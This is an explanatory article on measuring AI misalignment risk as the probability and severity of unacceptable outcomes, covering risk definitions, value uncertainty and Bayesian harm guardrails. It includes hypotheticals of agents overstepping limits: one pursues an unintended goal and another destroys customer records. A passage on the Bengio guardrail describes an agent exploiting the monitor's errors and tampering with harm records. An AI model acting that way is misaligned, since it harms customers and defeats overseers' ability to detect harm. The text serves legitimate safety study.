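# Misalignment risk as the probability and severity of unacceptable outcomes

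## The definition, its origin and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, *misalignment* is the general term for a conflict between an AI system's behaviour or goals and what people want from it. "Misalignment risk" has two common meanings. The first is the probability that a system has goals its developers did not intend. The second is the probability that the system's behaviour leads to unacceptable outcomes, together with the severity of those outcomes. The second meaning comes from engineering, where analysts have described the risks of reactors and rail shipments this way for decades.

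An example with invented figures introduces the terms. Suppose a company runs an AI agent (a program that acts on its own through software tools) to clear old files from its servers each night. The agent deletes any file that nobody has opened for a year, provided the server lists a second copy. On most nights this saves the staff about $50 of work. Occasionally the agent deletes a file that somebody still needs, and the staff spend $200 restoring it from backup. About one night in a thousand, the listed second copy is a broken link, the agent deletes the only set of a customer's records, and the company loses $40,000.

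| What happens during the night | Probability | Loss | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old files go, nobody misses them | 0.990 | −$50 | 0 |
| A needed file goes, staff restore it | 0.009 | $200 | 0 |
| The only copy of customer records goes | 0.001 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed, and risk here always means the risk of a policy. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions up to a fixed horizon. In this example, a trajectory is one night's run and the horizon is morning. A *loss function* gives each trajectory a number, with higher numbers being worse, so a saving of $50 counts as a loss of −$50. The policy's *outcome profile* consists of the losses and their probabilities.

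The last column of the table depends on what the company has declared unacceptable in advance, which is the destruction of customer records. The trajectories in which records are destroyed form the *unacceptable set*, and the chance of ending up in it, 0.001, is the *violation probability*. *Severity* is how bad an unacceptable trajectory is, as scored by the loss function, and it is zero for every acceptable one. The restoration therefore has zero severity, even though it costs $200.

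Over many nights, the average loss is −$7.70 a night, which is an average gain. The *expected severity*, which is the violation probability times the average severity of a violation, is $40 a night. Both figures are correct, but a manager who looked only at the average loss would not know about the outcome in the table's third row.

The probabilities depend on both the policy and the *scenario generator*, the model that assigns probabilities to the situations a policy may face. Here, those situations depend on how many broken links the server holds. If the same agent were moved to a server with ten times as many broken links, the violation probability would rise to roughly one in a hundred.

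### Risk as probability and severity

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a general form to tables like this one. They were consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, and they began by separating risk from uncertainty. An heir who does not yet know whether an estate is worth $1 million or $2 million is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither result is a loss. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

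R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

People often describe risk as probability *times* consequence. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading and preferred probability *and* consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $40,000 has the same product as a certain loss of $40, but few companies would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead summarized risk as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of exceeding it. Because the analyst is usually unsure of the frequencies as well, they ended up with a family of curves at different levels of confidence. When the curves for two designs cross, neither design is simply riskier than the other. Anyone who wants a ranking has to use a utility function, a rule that scores how good or bad each result is, and loses a great deal of information by doing so.

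They also addressed an objection that critics had raised against a large American study of reactor safety: a list of scenarios is finite, but the possibilities are not, and the scenario to worry about is the one nobody thought of. They proposed adding a last category, "other", and estimating its probability like any other. The estimate uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, and the evidence is that nothing in this category has happened in all the years of experience so far. This works better for turbines than for AI agents, because an industry with many plant-years of operation has much more evidence of this kind than an agent that has run for six weeks.

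ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Two international standards bodies publish the guide for people who draft safety standards. IEC's vocabulary entry *risk* (2013) credits the wording to the guide's 1999 edition. Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page in May 2026, uses the same definition except that it refers to "an occurrence" of harm.

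The word "combination" leaves the arithmetic open. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, a paper on safety equipment with a road tunnel as its case study, describes multiplication as one common way to combine the two parts. Some analysts, he adds, replace the numbers for severity with labels such as "Minor" and "Major", which spares them from putting a price on lives. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, turned the same definition into a formula for self-driving cars:

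R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz, with z running over the set B

Here B is the set of harmful events, which in this case are collisions. Each z describes the positions, headings and speeds of the two vehicles, s(z) is the severity of a collision between them, and p(z) is the probability density of z. The car's controller has to keep R at or below a tolerance ε. R is the continuous form of the expected severity used for the file agent. Somebody has to supply B, s and p separately, and then decide that averaging is the right way to combine them.

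### Duffey's definition

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, applied this way of thinking to AI alignment. He treats alignment risk as "the probability and severity of unacceptable outcomes under explicitly modeled uncertainty", and his model includes uncertainty about values and the limits that a governing institution sets. The phrase comes from a passage contrasting his approach with off-policy evaluation, which typically uses logged data to estimate the average reward a policy would earn. Averages can hide this risk. In his worked example, two policies earn nearly the same average reward, but one breaks the declared limit almost four times as often as the other.

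"Unacceptable outcomes" covers more than "harm" does in the safety standards. Guide 51 limits harm to injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Duffey's unacceptable set can include anything an institution prohibits, even an action that hurts nobody. Duffey also requires the analyst to declare the scenario generator, and every result holds only for that generator.

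Compared with the engineering definitions, the larger novelty is *value uncertainty*, uncertainty about which utility function to use to judge the outcomes. The company in the example values the lost records at $40,000, but its customters might value them at $400,000. An analyst who gives each view equal weight gets an expected severity of $220 a night instead of $40, though nothing about the agent or the servers has changed.

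Duffey calls a policy *admissible* when its violation probability and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, each stay within a set limit. He offers no single formula for the risk, and he considers expected benefit only among admissible policies. Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a much larger risk may be perfectly acceptable if it brings enough benefit. Fixed limits rule out that trade, since a policy that exceeds one fails however useful it is. Duffey describes the limits as institutional decisions, not moral facts, so an institution could weigh the benefits when it sets them. This would reduce the disagreement but not remove it.

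The definition has little authority so far. It comes from *Admissibility Alignment*, a 24-page preprint by a single author, Duffey, who submitted it on 5 January 2026. The preprint appears to have received no review, citations or public discussion apart from machine-written summaries.

Parts of this definition are older, and other writers had come close to the same idea. The Alignment Forum post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines an "impact aligned" agent as one that takes no actions people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed running AI training processes through many simulated environments with specific criteria for failure. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) treats the risk of harm that remains after every safety measure as acceptable only if it is limited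 and justified and its assessment stays open to revision.

### Bad outcomes and misaligned goals

Much of the literature uses "misalignment" to describe the system itself or the reasons for its behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions of this sort. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith reserves the word for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Policy institutes tend to use similar definitions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, CSIS, another think tank, counts any departure from what developers or users intended as misalignment, even when a chatbot misses the context and recommends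 walking to the car wash. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes a risk category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones.

The probability of misaligned goals is a different quantity from the probability of an unacceptable outcome, though one enters into the other. Write M for the event that a system has goals its developers did not intend, and V for a violation. Then

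P(V) = P(M) × P(V | M) + P(not M) × P(V | not M)

The goal-based meaning of misalignment risk concerns P(M). The outcome-based meaning concerns P(V), together with the severities.

The file agent can have exactly the goal its developers intended and still destroy the records because of a broken link. Suppose evaluators estimate that a similar agent on a badly kept server has a 1 per cent chance of having unintended goals, and that the chance of a violation is 10 per cent if it does and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a violation is then about 2.1 per cent, and about 95 per cent of that comes from cases in which the agent's goals are as intended.

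Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned artificial general intelligence would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. If they are right, work that lowers P(M) can raise P(V), at least when the scenario generator includes malicious users.

The reverse case is an agent whose training has given it an unintended goal, such as making the reported free space as large as possible by any means. It can only propose deletions, and a member of staff checks each proposal against the backups. If the chance of unintended goals is 90 per cent, and the chance of a violation is 0.01 per cent with them and 0.001 per cent without them, the violation probability is about 0.009 per cent. This is more than two hundred times lower than for the agent whose goals were almost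 certainly fine.

That figure stays low only while the checking continues. If the company later gives the agent direct access to the servers over an unstaffed weekend, P(V | M) may rise sharply, and an evaluation whose scenario generator included no such weekends would not have predicted the rise. This seems to be the best reason to assess goals separately, because knowing a system's goals helps somewhat in predicting what it will do in situations nobody listed, while an outcome profile covers only the situations that went into it. Duffey writes that alignment "is not a property of internal cognition" and locates it in external behaviour alone. An evaluator can use his measure without accepting that claim, and can treat evidence about goals as evidence about P(V | M).

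*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. It also argues that unless someone specifies the relevant intention beforehand, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. The outcome measure avoids the problem of hindsight, because the analyst specifies which outcomes are unacceptable and estimates their probability before anything goes wrong, but it does not adequately answer the rest of the objection. A high figure does not identify the cause, so a company that learns its figure is $40 a night still has to find the broken link. Accidents and misuse can also make up most of the figure, so calling it "misalignment risk" invites the confusion that the paper describes.

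### Five choices behind one number

Anyone who computes the measure has to choose a scenario generator, an unacceptable set, a loss function, a combining rule and an estimator. The tenfold rise on the server with more broken links came from the scenario generator alone. The other choices can change the result just as easily.

Suppose the company decides that deleting any needed file is intolerable, even if staff can restore it. The unacceptable set now includes the second row of the table, so the violation probability rises from 0.001 to 0.010, while the expected severity rises only from $40 to $41.80. Suppose instead that the company keeps the original set but adopts its customers' valuation of the records. This changes the loss function, so the expected severity rises tenfold, to $400, while the violation probability stays at 0.001.

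Such a change may go unnoticed, depending on the *risk functional*, the rule that turns a whole outcome profile into one number. Some analysts report only how often things fail. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, allows that risk can simply be the probability of failure within a given time, although a quantitative analysis normally covers the consequences too. On the original table, the violation probability is 0.001, the expected severity is $40, and the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of nights is $796. This agent would therefore meet a $500 limit on expected severity but exceed the same limit on CVaR.

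In practice, the analyst has to estimate these figures from simulations or trials, and the estimator is the method for doing so. If the company tests the agent on 200 simulated nights, the chance that no customer records disappear on any of them is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent. If none disappear, an evaluator who reports the observed frequency will put the violation probability at zero.

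## How the uncertainty about a policy's outcomes is modelled

The file agent's probabilities came ready-made. For a real agent, Duffey works them out by simulation, and each simulated run has four steps:

1. Draw a world from the scenario generator. For the file agent, a world is a particular server with its links, its users and the other programs running on it.
2. Draw a set of values, meaning a view of how good or bad each result would be.
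3. Run the policy in that world up to the horizon.
4. Record the trajectory and score it by the values from step 2.

After many runs, the recorded trajectories approximate the policy's *trajectory distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible course of events. The scores approximate its outcome profile. Duffey writes the trajectory distribution as an integral:

P(τ | π) = ∫ ∫ P(τ | π, ω, θ) P_G(ω) P(θ) dθ dω

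Here π is the policy, τ a trajectory, ω a world and θ a set of values. P_G(ω) is the probability of world ω under the generator G, and P(θ) is the weight given to the set of values θ. The formula is a weighted average. Suppose 95 per cent of the company's servers are well maintained, with a 0.05 per cent chance of losing customer records on a given night, and the other 5 per cent are neglected, with a 1.05 per cent chance. The average chance is 0.1 per cent, or 0.001, the figure in the file agent's table.

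The integral over θ often makes no difference to this distribution. The file agent has no information about how much the customers value their records, so it behaves the same way whichever θ the analyst draws. The analyst needs θ to score the trajectory, so each θ has to stay paired with its τ. The formula also multiplies P_G(ω) by P(θ), which assumes that worlds and values are independent. That can be wrong, because losing records is far worse during a tax audit, and an audit is part of the world. Duffey allows the analyst to draw the two jointly, but a joint distribution then has to replace the product.

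He names five sources of uncertainty, each of which the file agent can illustrate:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The world | The server may hold ten broken links or a thousand |
| Randomness in the policy | A language model picks the agent's next step partly at random, so the same log leads to a deletion on Monday and not on Tuesday |
| Evolution of the trajectory | Another program happens to rebuild the file index at 2 a.m., and the agent works from a different list afterwards |
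| Values | The lost records may count as $40,000 or as $400,000 |
| Constraints | The filter that recognizes customer records misses some, so a run that destroyed records may pass as clean |

The boundaries between the five components are partly a matter of convenience. If the generator fixes the time of every index rebuild in advance, the rebuild belongs to the world and not to the evolution of the trajectory. Later in the preprint, Duffey gives a different list of three: uncertainty about outside conditions, about values, and about the beliefs or forecasts that the policy itself relies on. The list of five does not include beliefs and forecasts as a separate component. He does insist that every published result state which components varied and which the analyst held fixed. In his own worked example, only the world varies.

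### Chance and ignorance

Engineers call uncertainty *aleatory* when it comes from chance and *epistemic* when it comes from ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Uncertainty about the state of one server is therefore aleatory for an insurer who covers thousands of servers and will never inspect any of them, but epistemic for an administrator who could inspect that server. Because the classification depends on who is building the model, analysts sometimes check whether changing it would change their conclusions. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, examined this question for the safety margins of nuclear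 plants whose operators want to extend the plants' working lives.

Duffey's integral averages over both chance and ignorance. This is harmless for a single run, but it can make the estimated risk over many runs badly wrong.

Suppose a company plans to deploy an agent at 100 customer sites. Its evaluators have 90 per cent credence (degree of belief) that the agent is sound and fails in 0.1 per cent of deployments. They have 10 per cent credence that it has a defect their tests missed, in which case it fails in 20 per cent. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 per cent, and this is the right probability of failure for any one deployment. For all 100 together, the result depends on whether the analyst treats 2.09 per cent as pure chance or keeps the two cases apart:

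| Over 100 deployments | 2.09% as pure chance | Mixture of the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 88% | 19% |
| Probability of ten or more failures | under 0.01% | 10% |

The mixture gives the company a much better chance of seeing no failures. It also gives a one-in-ten chance of a disaster, because the company should expect about 20 failures if the defect is real. The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

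A simulation can easily produce the wrong column. Duffey's estimators use independent runs, each in a newly drawn world. If one run stands for one deployment, the simulation samples whether the defect exists separately for each site, even though all 100 sites use the same agent. To get the mixture, the analyst has to draw the world once and keep it for all 100 deployments, or treat the whole rollout as a single trajectory.

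The appropriate response to early results also differs between the two columns. If failures are pure chance at a known rate, the rate for the next site is still 2.09 per cent after a failure at the first. Under the mixture, a failure at the first site raises the credence in the defect from 10 to about 96 per cent, while ten deployments without a failure lower it from 10 to about 1.2 per cent. A company that deploys one site at a time and halts at the first failure therefore cuts its expected number of failures from 2.09 to 0.19. However, there is a roughly 9 per cent chance that the agent is sound and a failure stops the rollout anyway.

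Kaplan and Garrick marked this distinction by using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. A person can give one number for the chance that the next toss of a coin lands heads, but predicting the share of heads in 10,000 tosses requires a curve that shows how probable each share is. Averaging the curve gives the single number, but that number isn't enough to reconstruct the curve. An evaluator who publishes only the 2.09 per cent therefore leaves out the curve, which the company needs to plan 100 deployments.

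### Uncertainty about values

Averaging over values was simple in the file agent's case because the company and its customers disagreed only about a price, and both prices were in dollars. Averaging is risky when two utility functions have no common unit.

The trouble is that a utility function has no natural scale. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, restate the standard result, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern: a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive linear transformation. Multiply all its values by 100, or add 7 to each, and it still ranks every policy in the same order. But an average of two functions changes if the analyst multiplies only one of them by 100. Suppose the company scores losses in dollars and the customers score them in points, and the analyst gives each view equal weight:

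| Policy | Company's expected loss | Customers', out of 100 | Average | Customers', out of 10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 40 | 3 | 21.5 | 300 | 170 |
| Ask staff first | 60 | 1 | 30.5 | 100 | 80 |

Deleting at once looks better when the customers' points are out of 100, but rescaling the points to be out of 10,000 makes asking first look better, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

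Measures of the worst cases are even more sensitive to the choice of units. Suppose the company's losses never exceed 100, while the customers' losses exceed 100 in a tenth of trajectories. With equal weights, the runs in which the customers' losses exceed 100 make up the worst 5 per cent of all scored runs, so the company's losses have no effect on the CVaR for that 5 per cent.

Every way of setting a common scale involves a judgement about values. Losses can be priced if everyone accepts that money can measure them. An analyst can also rescale every function to run from 0 for the best trajectory to 1 for the worst, but this gives the same influence to a person who regards the worst case as a nuisance and to one who regards it as a catastrophe. The scale also changes whenever somebody adds a worse trajectory to the model. Duffey gives no rule for choosing a scale. He suggests that θ might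 represent an institution's preference weights, and if these are weights within one utility function, that function already supplies the scale. If θ ranges over the views of different people, a common scale still has to be chosen.

An analyst can avoid needing a common scale by applying each loss function separately instead of averaging them. The company could require a policy to stay within the limits under both its own loss function and its customers'. The violation probability is also easier to handle than the CVaR, because it only requires knowing whether a trajectory is acceptable under each view. However, each strict view adds grounds for rejecting a policy, so a policy may fail because of one view that almost nobody holds.

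The weights in P(θ) can represent either ignorance or how much say each side gets. If the company doesn't know what its customers want, a weight of one half expresses ignorance, and a survey could change it. If both sides know exactly what they want and disagree, the weight describes how much say each side gets, which a survey can't settle. *Acceptable Misalignment* lists the choice of who may legitimately select the values among the main difficulties of alignment, along with the fact that values change over time. If the analyst draws θ at the start and keeps it for the whole run, the model can't represent such change.

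### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

Everything so far assumes that someone can assign probabilities to the possible worlds. *Acceptable Misalignment* disputes this for robots that keep learning after their designers release them. Designers don't know what such a robot will learn, what people will use it for, or how its arrival will change the places where it works. On this view, these are unknowns rather than uncertainties, and even simulated scenarios are a risky guide because nobody knows how probable they are. Changes to the robot's surroundings are a particular problem for a scenario generator, because they mean that a policy can alter the distribution of worlds from which the analyst was drawing. This would happen, for example, if staff stopped checking backups because an agent had run well for a year.

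Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected the objection, because they held that probability is the right tool precisely when data are missing, since it measures a state of knowledge. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick added that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figures. The basket comparison explains what a stated probability means, but it gives no method for finding the number. Two well-informed evaluators of a new agent may well disagree, with one putting the chance of a hidden defect at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

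### Declaring the generator

Duffey's results depend on the declared generator, the tools and human checks in the simulation, the chosen distribution over values, and the chosen limits. He does not claim that they describe real-world frequencies. The generator may be a simulator built from physics or rules, a world model trained on past interactions, a mixture of real logs and synthetic stress cases, or a collection of scenarios from red teams (people who try to make a system fail). Anyone who publishes a result has to state the generator's assumptions, vary its main parameters, and check it against known conditions, much as banks test their models on past data.

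In Duffey's example, the violation probability depends heavily on the chance that conditions worsen. The system runs for 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn bad permanently. His aggressive policy gains 1.2 in a normal step and loses 2 in a bad one, and it loses a further 10 when conditions turn. A run counts as a violation if its total is −40 or lower, which happens only if conditions turn within the first four steps. The violation probability is therefore 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. It would be 3.9 per cent if the chance per step were 1 per cent, and 15.1 per cent if the chance were 4 per cent. An institution that allowed a violation probability of up to 5 per cent would accept the policy at a 1 per cent chance per step but reject it at the 2 per cent that Duffey picked for illustration.

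Duffey also writes that a modest increase in bad conditions can affect tail risk disproportionately and leave expected utility largely unchanged, but his example shows the opposite. If the chance per step rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the aggressive policy's expected utility falls from 8.8 to 5.6, while its CVaR rises only from 47.4 to 48.4. The worst runs were already about as bad as the example allows, and the higher chance mostly spoils runs that would otherwise have been good. Evaluators therefore need to run the sensitivity tests rather than guess which measure will change more.

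Duffey says people should read a poorly calibrated generator's results as "bounds under stated assumptions". This seems too generous, because a result is neither an upper nor a lower bound unless somebody shows whether it is too high or too low. A generator that leaves out a bad situation gives a figure below the true one, while a generator that includes too many attacks gives a figure above it.

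Declaring the generator makes clear what a result is based on and lets others repeat it, but it also limits what can be concluded from the result. Two companies with different generators cannot compare their figures, and a customer cannot use either figure to predict how often the agent will fail next year. Red-team collections show this limitation most clearly, because the share of scenarios in which an agent fails depends on which scenarios the team chose to write.

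### Sets of probability distributions

If the evidence doesn't single out one distribution, an analyst can work with several. The economic theory of this approach started from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, which Gilboa and Schmeidler describe. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is either red or black. People know that urn A holds 50 of each colour, but they aren't told the mix in urn B. They can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, and they win $100 if they are right. They tend to be indifferent between red and black within an urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

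No single probability fits these choices. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that black has a probability below one half in B. Preferring red from A to red from B implies the same for red, and the two probabilities would then add up to less than one. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, suggest that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one distribution. They consider a whole set C and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility:

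J(f) = min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP

If a person thinks urn B may hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, and values each dollar equally, a bet on either colour from B is worth $30 to them, compared with $50 for a bet on either colour from A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, most of them standard. Two are less familiar. Under *uncertainty aversion*, a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50 per cent chance of winning from urn B, whatever the urn contains. *Certainty-independence* weakens an axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. It requires that if a person prefers f to g, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure outcome does not reverse the preference.

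For a policy's risk, the rule means taking the highest expected loss over the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets this alongside a stricter use of the same set, in which one option counts as better only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. To see how the rules differ, return to the company with 100 sites and suppose it also has a cautious version of the agent, which fails in 3 per cent of deployments whether or not the defect exists:

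| Rule | Ordinary agent | Cautious agent | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pooled rates | 2.09% | 3% | Ordinary |
| Compare highest rates | 20% | 3% | Cautious |
| Require a lower rate in both cases | 0.1% or 20% | 3% | No verdict |

If the company judges a policy by its highest rate, it does not have to defend its 10 per cent credence in the defect, but that credence no longer affects the result. The ordinary agent scores 20 per cent whether the evaluators consider the defect a serious possibility or a remote one, so the score depends on whether they include the defect in the set. The theorem does not settle that decision, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's preferences, and a timid person and a bold one with the same evidence can have different sets and both satisfy the axioms. If an analyst includes every conceivable distribution, every useful policy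 will fail.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use evidence to decide which possibilities stay in the set. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous gives the wrong answer if the right member is in the minority. But the committee's highest estimate of the danger is never lower than the right member's.

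In the formal version, a guardrail checks each action that an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit. Harm is a yes-or-no event. Each theory has a *prior*, its probability before the data are considered, and a *posterior*, its probability after being updated on the data with Bayes' theorem. The simplest result covers data that are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm. With enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and the result doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the data it produces are not independent draws.

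For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If β is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory still in the set

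The company with 100 sites can apply this to its two theories, that the agent is sound (prior 0.9) and that it has the defect (prior 0.1). For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, δ is 0.05, so β has to be below 0.005, and the company chooses 0.004. At the start both theories are in the set and the bound is 20 per cent. After 15 clean deployments, the posterior of the defect theory drops below 0.004, so that theory leaves the set and the bound falls to 0.1 per cent. If the defect is real, the chance of 15 clean deployments is 3.5 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent the guarantee allows.

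With more theories, the guarantee requires a stricter guardrail, which reduces the agent's reward. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 theories with equal priors. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore needs β below about 0.00005. With β close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With β close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

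Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions in the experiment when the limit was a 10 per cent chance of explosion per action. With 25 actions at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping a policy's violation probability low with such a guardrail therefore requires a limit per action far below the limit per trajectory. The bound also doesn't measure severity, because the framework only records whether harm happens.

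Bengio and colleagues note that computing the posteriors exactly is infeasible for realistic theories, and that a neural network that approximates them will make errors, which the agent might learn to exploit. They also describe a problem with records of harm. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when somebody records harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the second theory. A small enough β keeps both theories in the set until the first tampering, so the guardrail could block that first attempt, provided tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

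The guarantee also requires that the true theory be on the list with a prior above zero, and choosing β requires some idea of how large that prior is. If the agent's real problem is a fault that appears only on unstaffed weekends, neither of the company's two theories is true and the 95 per cent guarantee does not apply. Adding Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" to the list does not solve this, because a theory has to predict the data and the chance of harm from each action, and "other" predicts neither. An analyst could assume that every action is certain to cause harm under "other", but the guardrail would then block everything for as long as "other" stayed in the set.

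## Which outcomes are unacceptable, and how far below the line they fall

In Bengio and colleagues' framework, harm either happens or it doesn't, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as harm. An institution can list forbidden events, such as destroying customer records, or set a cut-off on a trajectory's total value, such as a loss of $10,000 in one night. Duffey allows both and uses a cut-off in his worked example.

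The two methods classify some nights differently. If the file agent destroys the records of a customer who left years ago, and nobody ever asks for them, the agent has broken a rule against destroying records, but the loss costs nothing. If the agent deletes 60 needed files on another night, and staff restore them for $200 each, the $12,000 cost exceeds the cut-off, although nothing on the list has happened.

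A cut-off on total loss covers harms that nobody listed, provided the loss function counts them. It also lets gains offset damage. If the agent destroys records worth $40,000 on the same night that it frees enough space to cancel a $35,000 order for new disks, the net loss is $5,000, and the night's outcome is acceptable under any cut-off above that.

In Duffey's 20-step example, the two methods give very different results. When conditions turn bad, the aggressive policy incurs a one-time penalty of 10, which Duffey calls catastrophic. The cautious policy never incurs this penalty but earns 1.0 in a normal step instead of 1.2. Both policies lose the same amount in bad steps.

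| What counts as a violation | Aggressive policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| A total utility of −40 or lower (Duffey's line) | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| The penalty of 10 | 33.2% | 0% |

Conditions turn bad in about a third of runs, but usually late enough that the total stays above −40. If an institution forbade the penalty itself instead of setting a limit of −40 on the total, the aggressive policy's violation probability would be more than four times as high, and the cautious policy's would be zero.

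The line can also affect severity, because an analyst can count either the whole loss or only the part beyond the line. If conditions turn at the fourth step, the aggressive policy ends at −40.4, so the severity is either 40.4 or 0.4. The expected severity in whole losses is 3.5 for the aggressive policy and 0.8 for the cautious one. The expected excess is 0.4 for the aggressive policy and zero for the cautious one, whose violations all end at exactly −40. Counting only the excess is sensible if the line marks what an institution can absorb, such as a company's cash reserve. It suits destroyed records less well, because the damage begins with the first record. The file agent's $40,000 is a whole loss.

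### Who may set the line

Duffey lets the institution set the line, and official rules often do much the same. *Acceptable Misalignment* discusses two such rules on *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure this risk is acceptable. Under a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organizations should compare this risk with a declared tolerance. Neither fully defines "acceptable", and the paper's three conditions (limited, justified and open to revision) are meant to fill this gap.

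A risk is *limited* if there are credible limits to the harm. Probability and severity are central, but an assessor must also consider how many people face the risk and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, what resources the system has, and whether several small risks might add up to a serious one. A low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage. The loss function or the unacceptable set can account for most of these factors. Measuring how small harms accumulate also requires a longer horizon, because a trajectory that ends each morning cannot include damage that builds up over a year.

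Whether a risk is *justified* depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. An outcome profile lacks this information. If all the broken links are on the servers of the company's smallest customers, the violation probability is still 0.001, but those customers bear all of the risk. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) suggest a partial remedy in *Quantifying Harm*. They imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 of 100,000 people, one effectively at random and the other all within one identifiable group. To distinguish such policies, an analyst adds a penalty α to the total harm if the average harm in some group exceeds the average for everyone by β. The analyst has to list the groups beforehand, so the penalty doesn't protect groups left off the list.

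A penalty doesn't settle who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. The company picks the line and saves $50 a night, while its customers lose their records. The customers may have agreed only because they didn't know about the links or had no other supplier, and *Acceptable Misalignment* argues that such agreement doesn't make a risk ethically acceptable. The paper would leave the decision in each setting to a group of experts, including practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders. They would list the ways the system might fail and assess how likely and how severe each failure is. They could then approve the system, reject it, or require the risk to be reduced first. Someone would still have to appoint the group, and the paper leaves open who would oversee the process. It also covers only robots, leaving systems based on language models to future work.

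The assessment has to stay open to revision because circumstances change. Hotter weather, for example, has led to children burning themselves on playground equipment. But a company that can revise its line can also move it to fit a bad result, which declaring the unacceptable outcomes in advance should prevent. One way to allow revisions while guarding against this is to apply a new line only to later decisions and publish the old results under both lines. Readers could then see whether a change in the figures came from the agent or from the line.

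### Where the loss function starts counting

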